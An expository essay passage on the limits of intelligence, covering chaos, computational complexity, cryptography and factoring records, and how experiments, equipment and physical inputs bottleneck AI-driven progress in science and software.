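Each further step of forecast therefore requires another decimal digit of measurement. Forecasting twelve steps ahead instead of six requires a measurement a million times as accurate. Scientists call systems chaotic when small differences grow at this kind of rate. Even when the growth is slower than tenfold per step, improving accuracy by a given factor adds only a fixed number of steps to the forecast.

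Jeffrey Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023) applies this to a ball bouncing between round posts. If the ball hits a post at a slightly different point, it leaves at a different angle, and the difference is larger by the time it reaches the next post. If the difference grows fivefold at each bounce, an error the width of an atom becomes about as wide as the ball after twelve bounces. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more accurately than that would let us predict about four more bounces.

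Legg and Hutter remark that chaotic systems can be extremely difficult to compute but are not incomputable. A computer could indeed compute the ball's path for as long as we liked if we gave it the exact starting position. But nobody can measure that position exactly, and a faster computer doesn't make the measurement more accurate.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the systems that its builders would have to model. Pinball doesn't support this argument, because simple equations describe the ball very well, and people can't forecast its path either. It also isn't obvious that building an intelligent machine requires forecasting in detail what a brain, or anything else, will do. The limit applies to a certain kind of forecast, and an agent can be very intelligent without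 being able to make it.

Many goals don't require such a forecast. Someone who has watched a thousand games of pinball can say how often the ball goes down the left side. A casino makes money without predicting individual roulette spins.

An agent that can keep correcting its course also needs much less prediction. Suppose an agent wants to hold a system at a target value, but any deviation grows tenfold at each step. The agent measures the deviation to within 0.001 and pushes the system back by the measured amount. The remaining error of up to 0.001 grows to at most 0.01 by the next step, when the agent measures and pushes again. It can hold the system within 0.01 of the target for a million steps using a rough measurement each time. It would need a measurement accurate to about a million digits to do the same with a single push at the start. People balance a broomstick on one hand in the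 same way, without knowing where it will be leaning a minute later. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, let it come to rest, and then aim.

This is a strong reply to the claim that chaos makes intelligent agents helpless. But an agent can correct its course only if it can see what is happening, can influence it, and can do so before the error grows too large. For example, a pinball player can't affect the ball while it is bouncing between the posts at the top of the table.

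Even when an agent can't influence a system, it can often adjust its own plans. Nobody can steer a hurricane, but a city can wait to see where the storm is heading before it evacuates. It needs a forecast only as far ahead as the evacuation takes. If forecasts are good for three days and evacuating takes two, the city can wait for a good forecast. If evacuating takes five days, the mayor has to decide before anyone knows where the storm will go, and may decide wrongly however intelligent she is.

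## How much searching a problem takes, and how much cleverness can save

A mathematician trying to prove a theorem usually has all the facts needed, unlike a mayor who must decide whether to evacuate a city without knowing some fact about the weather. The axioms and rules of inference fit on a few pages, and they already settle whether the theorem follows, just as the rules of Hex settle how to win on a large board. The mathematician only has to work out the answer, so the inference from "solvable" to "solved by enough intelligence" should be strongest for problems like this.

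### Trying every proof

One way to find proofs takes no insight. Mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language so precise that a computer can check every step. A computer could therefore go through all the texts in that language in order of length and check whether each one proves a given statement. If a proof exists, the computer will eventually reach it. If there is no proof, the search never ends, and nobody can tell this from watching it run.

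The list grows far too fast for this to be useful. With 50 different characters, there are 50ⁿ texts of n characters. A computer that had checked a billion billion texts a second since the Big Bang would still be working through the texts of 21 characters, and a computer 50 times as fast would have got only about one character further. Proofs of interesting theorems run to thousands of characters or more, so anyone who wants one has to find it without going through the list.

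### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann guessed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on one straight line. This would imply that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. For 167 years nobody could prove Riemann's guess. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that computers can check.

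The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted every step. Two other programs had confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, since a correct proof of a different statement would not have settled the question.

Whatever follows from the axioms today also followed from them in 1859, so the problem was already solvable in principle. But the proof would have been very far down a list of all possible texts ordered by length. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team compressed it to about 76,000 lines. Even if those lines averaged only 20 characters, the number of possible texts of that length would have more than 2.5 million digits.

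Alpöge and Claude still had to search, though they needed only a tiny fraction of that search. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Alpöge began working on it in earnest on 6 October, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese account of the proof. He tried several approaches before a combination of existing methods led to a breakthrough on 15 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his work with AI produced over 250,000 pages.

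This is a very good case for the inference. The problem required only better thinking, which solved it after people had failed for 167 years. It is harder to say how much intelligence it took, or whose. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alessandro Masullo has also released a 900-page draft proof written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and Datta says it has gaps. If someone can fill them, human intelligence alone was nearly enough.

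Ideas from earlier mathematicians may also have shortened the search. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this proof used many things people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, the new proof seemed quite different to him.

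### A tour of twenty cities

We can measure more exactly how much work cleverness saves in the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 20 cities there are 19!/2 possible round trips, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checked a billion a second would take nearly two years to check them all.

In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that takes about 4 × 10⁸ steps, which the same computer could finish in under half a second. It works because the best way to complete a trip depends only on which cities the salesman has already visited and where he is now. Suppose he has left home, visited Paris and Rome, and reached Berlin. Whether he went to Paris or Rome first makes no difference to the rest of the trip, so he can keep the shorter of the two routes to Berlin and discard the other. There are about 20 trillion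 orders in which to visit the remaining 16 cities, so this one comparison eliminates that many round trips.

The method does this systematically. Let C(S, c) be the length of the shortest route that starts from home, visits every city in the set S, and ends at the city c in that set. If d(b, c) is the distance from b to c, then

C(S, c) = min over b of [C(S without c, b) + d(b, c)],

where b is any other city in S. The computer works out these lengths for small sets first and uses them for larger ones. There are about 2²⁰ sets, up to 20 choices of last city for each, and up to 20 choices of the city before it, which makes about 400 million steps.

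This is an enormous saving, but the number of steps still slightly more than doubles with each extra city. For 60 cities, the same computer would need more than 130,000 years.

For some problems, researchers have proved how much cleverness can save. One is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are grids of numbers with n rows and n columns. The method taught in schools takes about n³ operations. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, lists the improvements on that method. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and others reached 2.376 in 1990. By August 2026, it had fallen only to 2.371.

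Then in October OpenAI reduced the exponent to 2.25. For a matrix with 10,000 rows, that means roughly a billion operations instead of the school method's trillion. Such estimates ignore constant factors, which can be large enough to make the method useless in practice. In late November OpenAI proved that no method built from ordinary arithmetic operations can have a lower exponent. Gasarch admits in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered that someone might prove this. A more intelligent agent may still find a more convenient method of this kind, but not one with an exponent below 2.25.

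### A problem with no known shortcut

Held and Karp could discard most round trips because the trips share parts. Cryptographers try to design problems with no such structure. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits, called its hash. Computing the hash takes a fraction of a second, but if the function is secure, nobody knows a better way to recover the text from its hash than guessing.

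Suppose someone picks 256 random bits and publishes a 512-bit hash of them. Almost certainly only one choice of bits produces that hash, so the hash contains all the information needed to find them. Anyone trying to find the bits can guess as often as they like. But there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁷⁷. Trying them all within the present age of the universe would take more than 10⁴¹ computers, each making a billion billion guesses a second. At a kilogram each, the computers would together weigh more than a hundred billion suns.

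GreaterWrong's *General intelligence*, an article from the LessWrong online community, uses a longer hash to argue that a problem can have a known answer and still be too hard for any reasoner that fits inside the universe to work out. You pick a long random string and compute its "SHA-4096" hash, using a hypothetical function similar to ones in use today. You can then easily build an "agent" that finds the string by storing the string in it, and even a slip of paper with the string written on it would do. If the function is secure even against quantum computers, no other agent can find the string unless it looks inside your agent or tricks it into revealing the string.

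The extra length puts the search out of reach even for a quantum computer. A string of 4,096 bits has about 10¹²³³ possible values, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A quantum computer could search in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, which is about 10⁶¹⁶. The person who made the puzzle has the answer because they worked in the easy direction first and kept it, not because they are more intelligent than everyone else.

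The argument depends on the function being secure, but nobody has proved that any hash function is, and there may be a shortcut that nobody has found yet. According to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in November 2026 that he was virtually certain that AI companies had unpublished results that would break some of the encryption in use today, though he did not know what they were. But the argument requires only one secure function, and breaking some codes would not show that every code can be broken.

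### P versus NP

Whether problems like this must be hard is related to P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. The question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) explains it with Sudoku. Checking a completed puzzle takes seconds, but solving one may take a long time.

Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Every problem in P is also in NP. If every problem in NP is also in P, there is a method for quickly finding any proof of reasonable length, and no hash function is secure.

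Even so, the method might be too slow to be useful. If it took n¹⁰⁰ steps, a problem of size 10 would take 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Axios that if P equals NP, almost all cryptography would become "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

Leonid Levin showed in the 1970s how wide this gap can be. He described a program that looks for a solution by running every possible program side by side, giving more time to the shorter ones and checking whatever they produce. For any problem whose solutions are easy to check, it is slower than the best method by at most a constant factor, however large the problem gets. If P equals NP, Levin's program is therefore fast in the technical sense. But the factor doubles with each extra bit in the best program. If that program is 1,000 bits long, about two lines of text, the factor is around 10³⁰¹, and someone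 clever enough to write the program directly would avoid that slowdown.

In October 2026, OpenAI produced another saving that exists only in theory. Suppose a host has a list of conditions, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays at home", and wants to know whether any guest list satisfies them all. With n possible guests there are 2ⁿ lists. Computer scientists had conjectured that the time needed for such problems must grow exponentially with n, and OpenAI's model disproved this. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this doesn't establish that P equals NP, because growth can be slower than exponential and still faster than any fixed power. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates that the new method still tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (here, guests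 and conditions), a number nearly 40,000 digits long, so it is exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP. If they are right, then for some problems with easily checked solutions, no program is fast in every case, however intelligent its author. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, but P versus NP was still open at the beginning of December. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that people had considered VP ≠ VNP a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

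The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in an n × n matrix. The permanent is the sum of all the products you can form by multiplying n numbers, no two from the same row or column. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. A matrix with 20 rows has 20! products, or about 2 × 10¹⁸, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. The best known method for the permanent takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps, which is about a million for 20 rows and a trillion for 40.

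The new proofs show that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. But the minimum they establish grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ, so a cleverer method might still need far fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Two problems can look almost the same but differ enormously in how much searching they need, so solving one tells us little about whether a slightly more intelligent agent could solve the other.

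### Two factoring records

For problems between these extremes, progress often comes from combining better methods with more computing. One such problem is factoring, or finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. The encryption system RSA relies on factoring being hard. Anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying, but finding the factors of an 896-bit number, which has 270 digits, could take around 10¹³⁵ divisions if possible factors were tested one by one.

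Until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number anyone had publicly factored had 829 bits, a record set in 2020. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition used the company's AI coding agent, Devin, to factor an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit one. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

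The machines had been idle for lack of suitable software, and the software would have been much less useful without the machines. Economists call such inputs complements, and adding more of one alone soon stops helping. The agents' programming skill was valuable here partly because their companies already had the hardware.

We can estimate how far this combination will go from the usual formula for the number field sieve, the best practical factoring method. An 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and Weis said that many organizations with large collections of graphics processors could now break keys of that size. But a 2,048-bit number, the size of many RSA keys in use, takes about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit record. Buying more machines and tuning the same method can't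 make up that difference, so it would take a much better method or a different type of computer. Google published a new factoring algorithm in late November, but Infobae reports that Aaronson called it important in theory and of no practical use for breaking encryption.

### Good enough answers

Many of these results are about exact answers in the worst case, but people often don't need an exact answer or a method that handles every case. A delivery company doesn't have to plan routes for every conceivable map, and it would hardly notice a route 2 per cent longer than the best one. An intelligent agent that can't solve the problem as stated may therefore solve an easier one whose solution serves its goal nearly as well.

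Real cases are often much easier than the worst case. In 2006 researchers found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no tour was shorter. The Held-Karp method would have taken more than 2⁸⁵⁹⁰⁰ steps to do this.

A method can also guarantee a fairly good answer without finding the best one. Suppose that travelling directly between two cities is never longer than going through a third. A computer can quickly find the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities by repeatedly adding the shortest road that joins two separate parts. This network is shorter than the best tour, because removing one leg from that tour would leave a network that also connects every city. Driving along each road in the network once in each direction, but skipping any city already visited, therefore gives a tour at most twice as long as the best one.

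In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a better method, which guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Gasarch recalls that some people thought 1.5 was the limit and tried to prove it. In 2020 three researchers proved them wrong by lowering the figure by 1/10³⁶, an improvement too small to matter to a driver. One of the researchers, Nathan Klein, told Gasarch that he thinks the true limit is 4/3.

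For some problems, even good approximations are hard to find. Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class into two teams so that as many pairs of quarrelling children as possible are on different teams. Tossing a coin for each child separates half the pairs on average. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 88 per cent of the best possible result. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson explains in *Shtetl-Optimized* that this makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard method on a range of problems. "NP-hard" means that a fast way to do it would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. If P does not equal NP, then no fast method can guarantee the teacher 90 per cent for every class. This limit applies to the worst case. For a class of 30, a computer could easily try every division, since there are about 500 million.

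Approximation fails when a nearly correct answer is useless. Someone who guesses 255 of the 256 secret bits correctly gets a hash that looks unrelated to the right one, so they can't tell that they were close. Hoping for an easy case doesn't help either, because cryptographers choose hard ones.

Changing the problem may still work. A burglar can drill through a safe instead of finding its code, and a thief who wants to read an encrypted letter might do better to photograph the decrypted copy on the recipient's desk than to attack the encryption. But if the recipient has burned that copy and forgotten the key, the thief has only the encrypted copy to work from.

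## When thinking has to wait for experiments, materials and time

Proving a theorem takes little besides thinking and computing. Finding a cure for a cancer also takes cells, mice, laboratories and patients, and the researchers have to wait while the cells grow. More intelligence would surely help them, but how much depends on its marginal return when the supply of everything else stays fixed.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recommends thinking about advanced AI in these terms. He borrows the idea from economists and gives the example of an air force. If it has 50 planes and 40 pilots, hiring ten pilots lets it fly ten more planes, but hiring another ten adds nothing until it gets more planes.

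Amodei applies the idea to millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and repeats the description in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He thinks they would speed up progress enormously but would still have to wait for experiments and new hardware.

### Five limits

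Amodei lists five factors that limit or complement intelligence. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often can't choose their next experiment until they have seen the result of the last. Suppose a project needs ten four-month experiments in a row, with two months of thinking before each. It would take 60 months. If an AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take 40 months, which is only one and a half times as fast.

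Another limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have invented many theories but have too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by getting a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.

Some systems are also too complex to predict far ahead. Amodei's example is three bodies, such as stars, that pull on one another by gravity. Even an extremely powerful AI could generally predict their paths only slightly further ahead than people can today.

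People impose limits too, through their habits, laws and rules for testing medicines on patients. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.

The last limit is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer must use a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover away from a rock it will hit in one minute, however quickly they think. Engineers work within this limit by putting a computer on the rover to steer it.

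Slow experiments and missing data are reasons to doubt that a solvable problem will be solved, since they can hold us up even when a solution exists. Our failure to solve a problem is no reason for doubt if physical law forbids every solution, because that problem was never solvable.

### How much faster could biology go?

Amodei is still very optimistic about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from major discoveries, such as a new kind of microscope or a way to edit genes, which are made about once a year. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years.

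Amodei gives several reasons to think that these discoveries depend mainly on intelligence. The same few researchers often make more than one of them, which suggests skill more than luck in a long search. Many came from small projects that few people thought promising. Some could have come years earlier. For example, he says biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit any gene.

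The CRISPR example is less clear than he makes it sound. Biologists noticed the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but nobody showed by experiment that they were part of an immune system until 2007. Biologists therefore spent much of the delay finding out what the repeats were for. A cleverer biologist might have thought of the right experiment ten years sooner, but would still have had to grow the bacteria and expose them to viruses.

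Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. He thinks researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign hardware some minimum number of times to learn things that nobody can work out by logic. They can run many projects at once, but the steps within each project have to happen in order.

He also expects the other inputs to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but increasingly less over time as it is used to find ways around them, though never around physical law. For example, intelligence may not be able to speed up an animal experiment today, but it might lead to a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, or help reform the system of clinical trials. He expects AI to help build smarter AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because the same limits will apply to whatever the smarter AI tries to do.

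He has since kept to this view. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he contrasted the real world with chess and Go, where he thinks more intelligence keeps helping a player up to a very high level. In February 2026 he told Patel that he was confident of reaching the technical milestone soon but less sure when it would bring in money. Fortune (2026) reported that this uncertainty was why Anthropic was spending more cautiously than some of its rivals.

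### Combining intelligence with physical work

Amodei lists limits but gives no way to calculate their effect. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, provide a production function like the one Hanson had asked for. They divide the economy into physical work and intelligence. Physical work needs what they call effectors, things that act on the world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful. A better driver makes fewer useless movements with the excavator, but once there is no waste left, the size of the shovel still limits how much earth the driver can move.

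If P is the amount of physical input and I the amount of intelligence, total output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The number τ (tau) sets the weight given to physical input, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists call this a CES ("constant elasticity of substitution") function, with an elasticity of 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, as the software and the machines were in the factoring records. When ρ is between zero and one, they are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

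Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, so τ = ½, and physical input stays at 1. If ρ = −1, the equation becomes

Y = 1/(½ + ½/I) = 2I/(1 + I).

As I grows, the term ½/I shrinks towards nothing, so output approaches 2 but never gets there. If instead ρ = ½, the equation becomes

Y = (0.5 + 0.5√I)²,

which has no upper limit.

| Intelligence | Output if the inputs are complements | Output if they are substitutes |
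|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 2,550 |

The marginal return to intelligence starts at the same value in both columns. Raising intelligence from 1 to 1.1 raises output by 4.8 per cent in one and 4.9 per cent in the other. An economist who had seen only small increases in intelligence could hardly tell which equation was right, although the two give very different outputs for a very large increase.

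Kording and Marinescu believe that intelligence and physical input are complements. They conclude that if physical input stays fixed, the marginal return to intelligence falls towards zero, however fast AI improves. In one of their simulations, the amount of AI doubles every six months, and AI takes over all purely mental tasks within five years. Wages rise quickly and then level off. When they make the two inputs substitutes, with ρ = 0.25, and let the amount of AI double every two years, wages dip before AI has taken over all of these tasks, then grow for as long as the amount of AI does.

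The result therefore depends on ρ, which nobody has measured. Kording and Marinescu take an elasticity of 0.6 from estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.67. They reason that capital resembles physical input and labour resembles intelligence, but the comparison is loose because factory workers also lift, carry and assemble things. They chose the weight on physical input, 0.2, to illustrate a particular path for wages.

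Even if the inputs are complements, the limit on how much intelligence can raise output may be very high. With a weight of 0.2 and both inputs starting at 1, unlimited intelligence would multiply output by about 11 at the preferred value of ρ. The multiple is 5 at ρ = −1 and nearly ten million at ρ = −0.1, which is so high that people living in that economy would not feel very limited.

The limit also rises with physical input. In the worked example with complements, output cannot exceed twice the physical input, so doubling the number of machines doubles the limit. The capital stock used in the American economy grew by about 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024. If physical input keeps growing at that rate, the limit will double about every 21 years. If robots could build more robots and double their number every year, the limit would double every year too.

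Kording and Marinescu expect physical input to grow more slowly than AI. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 thirty years later. The price of having AI do a given task has been halving roughly every six months, and at that pace a fivefold drop takes about 14 months. But human engineers brought down the price of robots, and Kording and Marinescu take those engineers' pace as given in their model. Part of the disagreement is over whether much more intelligent engineers could do it faster.

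As evidence that the returns fall, Kording and Marinescu point out that each researcher's contribution to progress is declining by 8 to 10 per cent a year across fields. They add that computers and the internet never contributed more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth. Early AI chatbots saved Danish workers who used them about 3 per cent of their time. During the pandemic, pupils learned less through a screen than in a classroom, which suggests that good teaching materials need a teacher in the room.

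These findings fit their view, but most also fit other views. Researchers may achieve less each year because the easy discoveries are gone, in which case more intelligence might be what they need. Those chatbots could answer questions and draft text, but could not take over a day's work as current systems can. The schools are the best example, because pupils lost the physical presence of a teacher but kept most of the lessons.

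### Much more code and slightly more software

Programming gives a better test, because AI has already changed it a great deal and programmers leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They wanted to know how much of the extra work AI makes possible reaches software users.

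Developers who adopt AI may be busier than others to begin with. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer from the same week a year earlier who had been about as active over the preceding twelve weeks. They looked back a year because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. As a check, they applied the same method to programming tools that don't use AI.

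One study compared three generations of coding tools. The earliest suggests code as the developer types, the next edits files while the developer watches, and the newest works alone on a task and returns the result. Developers using the earliest tool made about 40 per cent more commits (saved sets of code changes). The increase rose to 140 per cent when they added the second tool and to 180 per cent when they added the third.

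The gains were much smaller at the later stages. Developers who used all three tools produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before and 2.8 times as many commits. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, which are finished versions packaged for users. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the changes, fit them together and decide what to release.

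They describe this with a chain of constant elasticity of substitution (CES) functions, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort. The pattern fits an elasticity of about 0.25, which means that code is a very poor substitute for the later human effort, and vice versa. Suppose that 1 per cent more code initially raises output at the next stage by half a per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would then raise that output by only 26 per cent if human effort at that stage stayed the same.

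Users may be another bottleneck. The number of new applications in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any of the three stores. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which from their data, and they also have little information about software that companies write for their own use.

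The study is good evidence that making one stage of a job much faster may hardly speed up the whole, but weaker evidence that intelligence itself has falling returns. Lines of code are a poor measure of how much thinking went into a program, since an AI may write far more of them than the program needs. Reviewing code and deciding whether a program is ready are also mostly thinking, so an AI that did them well could remove much of this bottleneck without new equipment. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow could not shorten the wait with a better reviewer.

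### Getting more out of each experiment

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how far AI can reduce the number of experiments in this way. It set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data, and compared AI models with 24 experts who had worked at places like Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

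The model or the expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but wrote none of the code. The same separate AI agent carried out the experiments for everyone, so a model couldn't win just by being a better programmer. Each participant could use one powerful graphics processor for up to 40 hours, within a total of 120 hours. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with whichever expert did best.

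The main measure was how much computing each participant needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03 on the same scale. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

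Here better thinking replaced part of a physical input. In the worked example with complements, even unlimited intelligence could only halve the physical input needed for a given output, and the model has already saved more than that. With Kording and Marinescu's preferred numbers, intelligence could cut physical input to about one-eleventh, and if the inputs are substitutes there may be no minimum. To find out which is right, researchers would have to see whether the savings level off as models improve. By October 2026 the savings showed no sign of levelling off, but the rapid trend was less than a year old.

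The models' final scores, after the full 40 hours, have improved more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months. So recent models reach a good result much faster than earlier ones did, while their best results have improved steadily.

One way to avoid running an experiment is to predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from the study, along with the results of earlier experiments in each series, and asked them to predict the scores. The baseline was to guess that each score would equal the previous one. The models closed about half the gap between this baseline and the best possible prediction.

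No prediction can be perfect, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different scores. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this variation by running 24 of the experiments nine times each. If the models keep improving at the same rate, they will close 90 per cent of the gap around October 2030, and researchers could then skip many experiments whose results are easy to predict.

Thinking longer also seemed to help, though by less. In one test, an older model had to write at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) between experiments unless the current one finished first. It got about 1.4 times as much out of its computing as before, for about 1.5 times the total cost, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance. The model often wrote down the score it expected and what would make it stop an experiment early.

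Conditions in the study favoured quick learning. Scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes, and the participants could check their progress whenever they liked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of both models fell by about half. The experts never faced this harder version, so they might have done worse too. The experts were also better at recognizing when a score improved by luck. The strongest first measured how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

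None of the 540 final solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. Most of the efficient runs combined known methods sensibly. The study also left out the choice of which problem to work on. Anthropic has built a test of that kind of judgement from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, but other researchers agree with its answers only about 77 per cent of the time, which shows how hard it is to say what good judgement is.

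### Fewer experiments and better equipment

Critics of the bottleneck view say that its defenders treat the present way of doing science as fixed. If a project needs n experiments in a row, and each takes a time t to plan and a time e to carry out, then the project takes

n × (t + e).

Faster thinking reduces only t. But a more intelligent researcher might also need fewer experiments, which reduces n, or invent faster ones, which reduces e. In the project with ten experiments of four months each, instant thinking left 40 months of waiting. If the researcher chose experiments well enough that five were sufficient, 20 months would be left.

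Amodei agrees that AI will help scientists choose experiments and learn more from each one. The dispute is mostly about how far the number of experiments needed can fall. Critics argue that people's brains are small and use little energy, yet people already differ greatly in how much they can learn from the same evidence. They see no reason to think that the best human scientist is anywhere near the limit of what can be learned from it. We also don't know what a much more intelligent agent could learn from existing data.

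Experiments are still needed once the basic laws of physics are known, although some critics question this because those laws fit on a postcard. First, the laws describe how things change but not what there is. Nobody could learn from them alone that dogs exist, or which proteins are in a particular tumour. Second, simulating a human body atom by atom would take far more computing power than anyone has, so it is quicker to give a drug to a patient and see what happens. A very intelligent agent would look for a simpler model of the body that was accurate enough, but it would need observations to check that model.

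Better equipment also takes time to build. Suppose a new machine would cut each experiment from four months to two, but would take a year to build. With instant thinking, the ten experiments would then take 12 + 10 × 2 = 32 months instead of 40. A project that needs only four experiments would take longer with the machine, at 12 + 4 × 2 = 20 months instead of 16. But the next project could use the machine from the start and finish ten experiments in 20 months.

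The marginal return to intelligence depends heavily on how long we are willing to wait. A laboratory is limited to its existing equipment for the next month, but over twenty years it can replace nearly all of it, and intelligence helps to decide what to replace it with. Critics are right that an estimate based on fixed equipment will be too low for the long run. But building new equipment also requires materials, tools and tests, all of which take time. A patient with a year to live may get no benefit from a machine that will make research twice as fast starting next year.

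### How long a drug trial takes

In his interview with Patel, Amodei speculated that clinical trials would become much faster as AI got better at designing drugs, and might take one year. Ruxandra Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed.

Only about one drug in ten that enters clinical trials turns out to be safe and effective. If AI raised this to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines. But each trial could still take as long as before, because researchers would still have to find patients, treat them and wait for the results.

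Teslo gives the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in older women. Experiments on rats predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work in people. About 84 per cent of the osteoporosis drugs that reach the last stage of trials succeed, compared with 58 per cent for drugs in general. But these trials still typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

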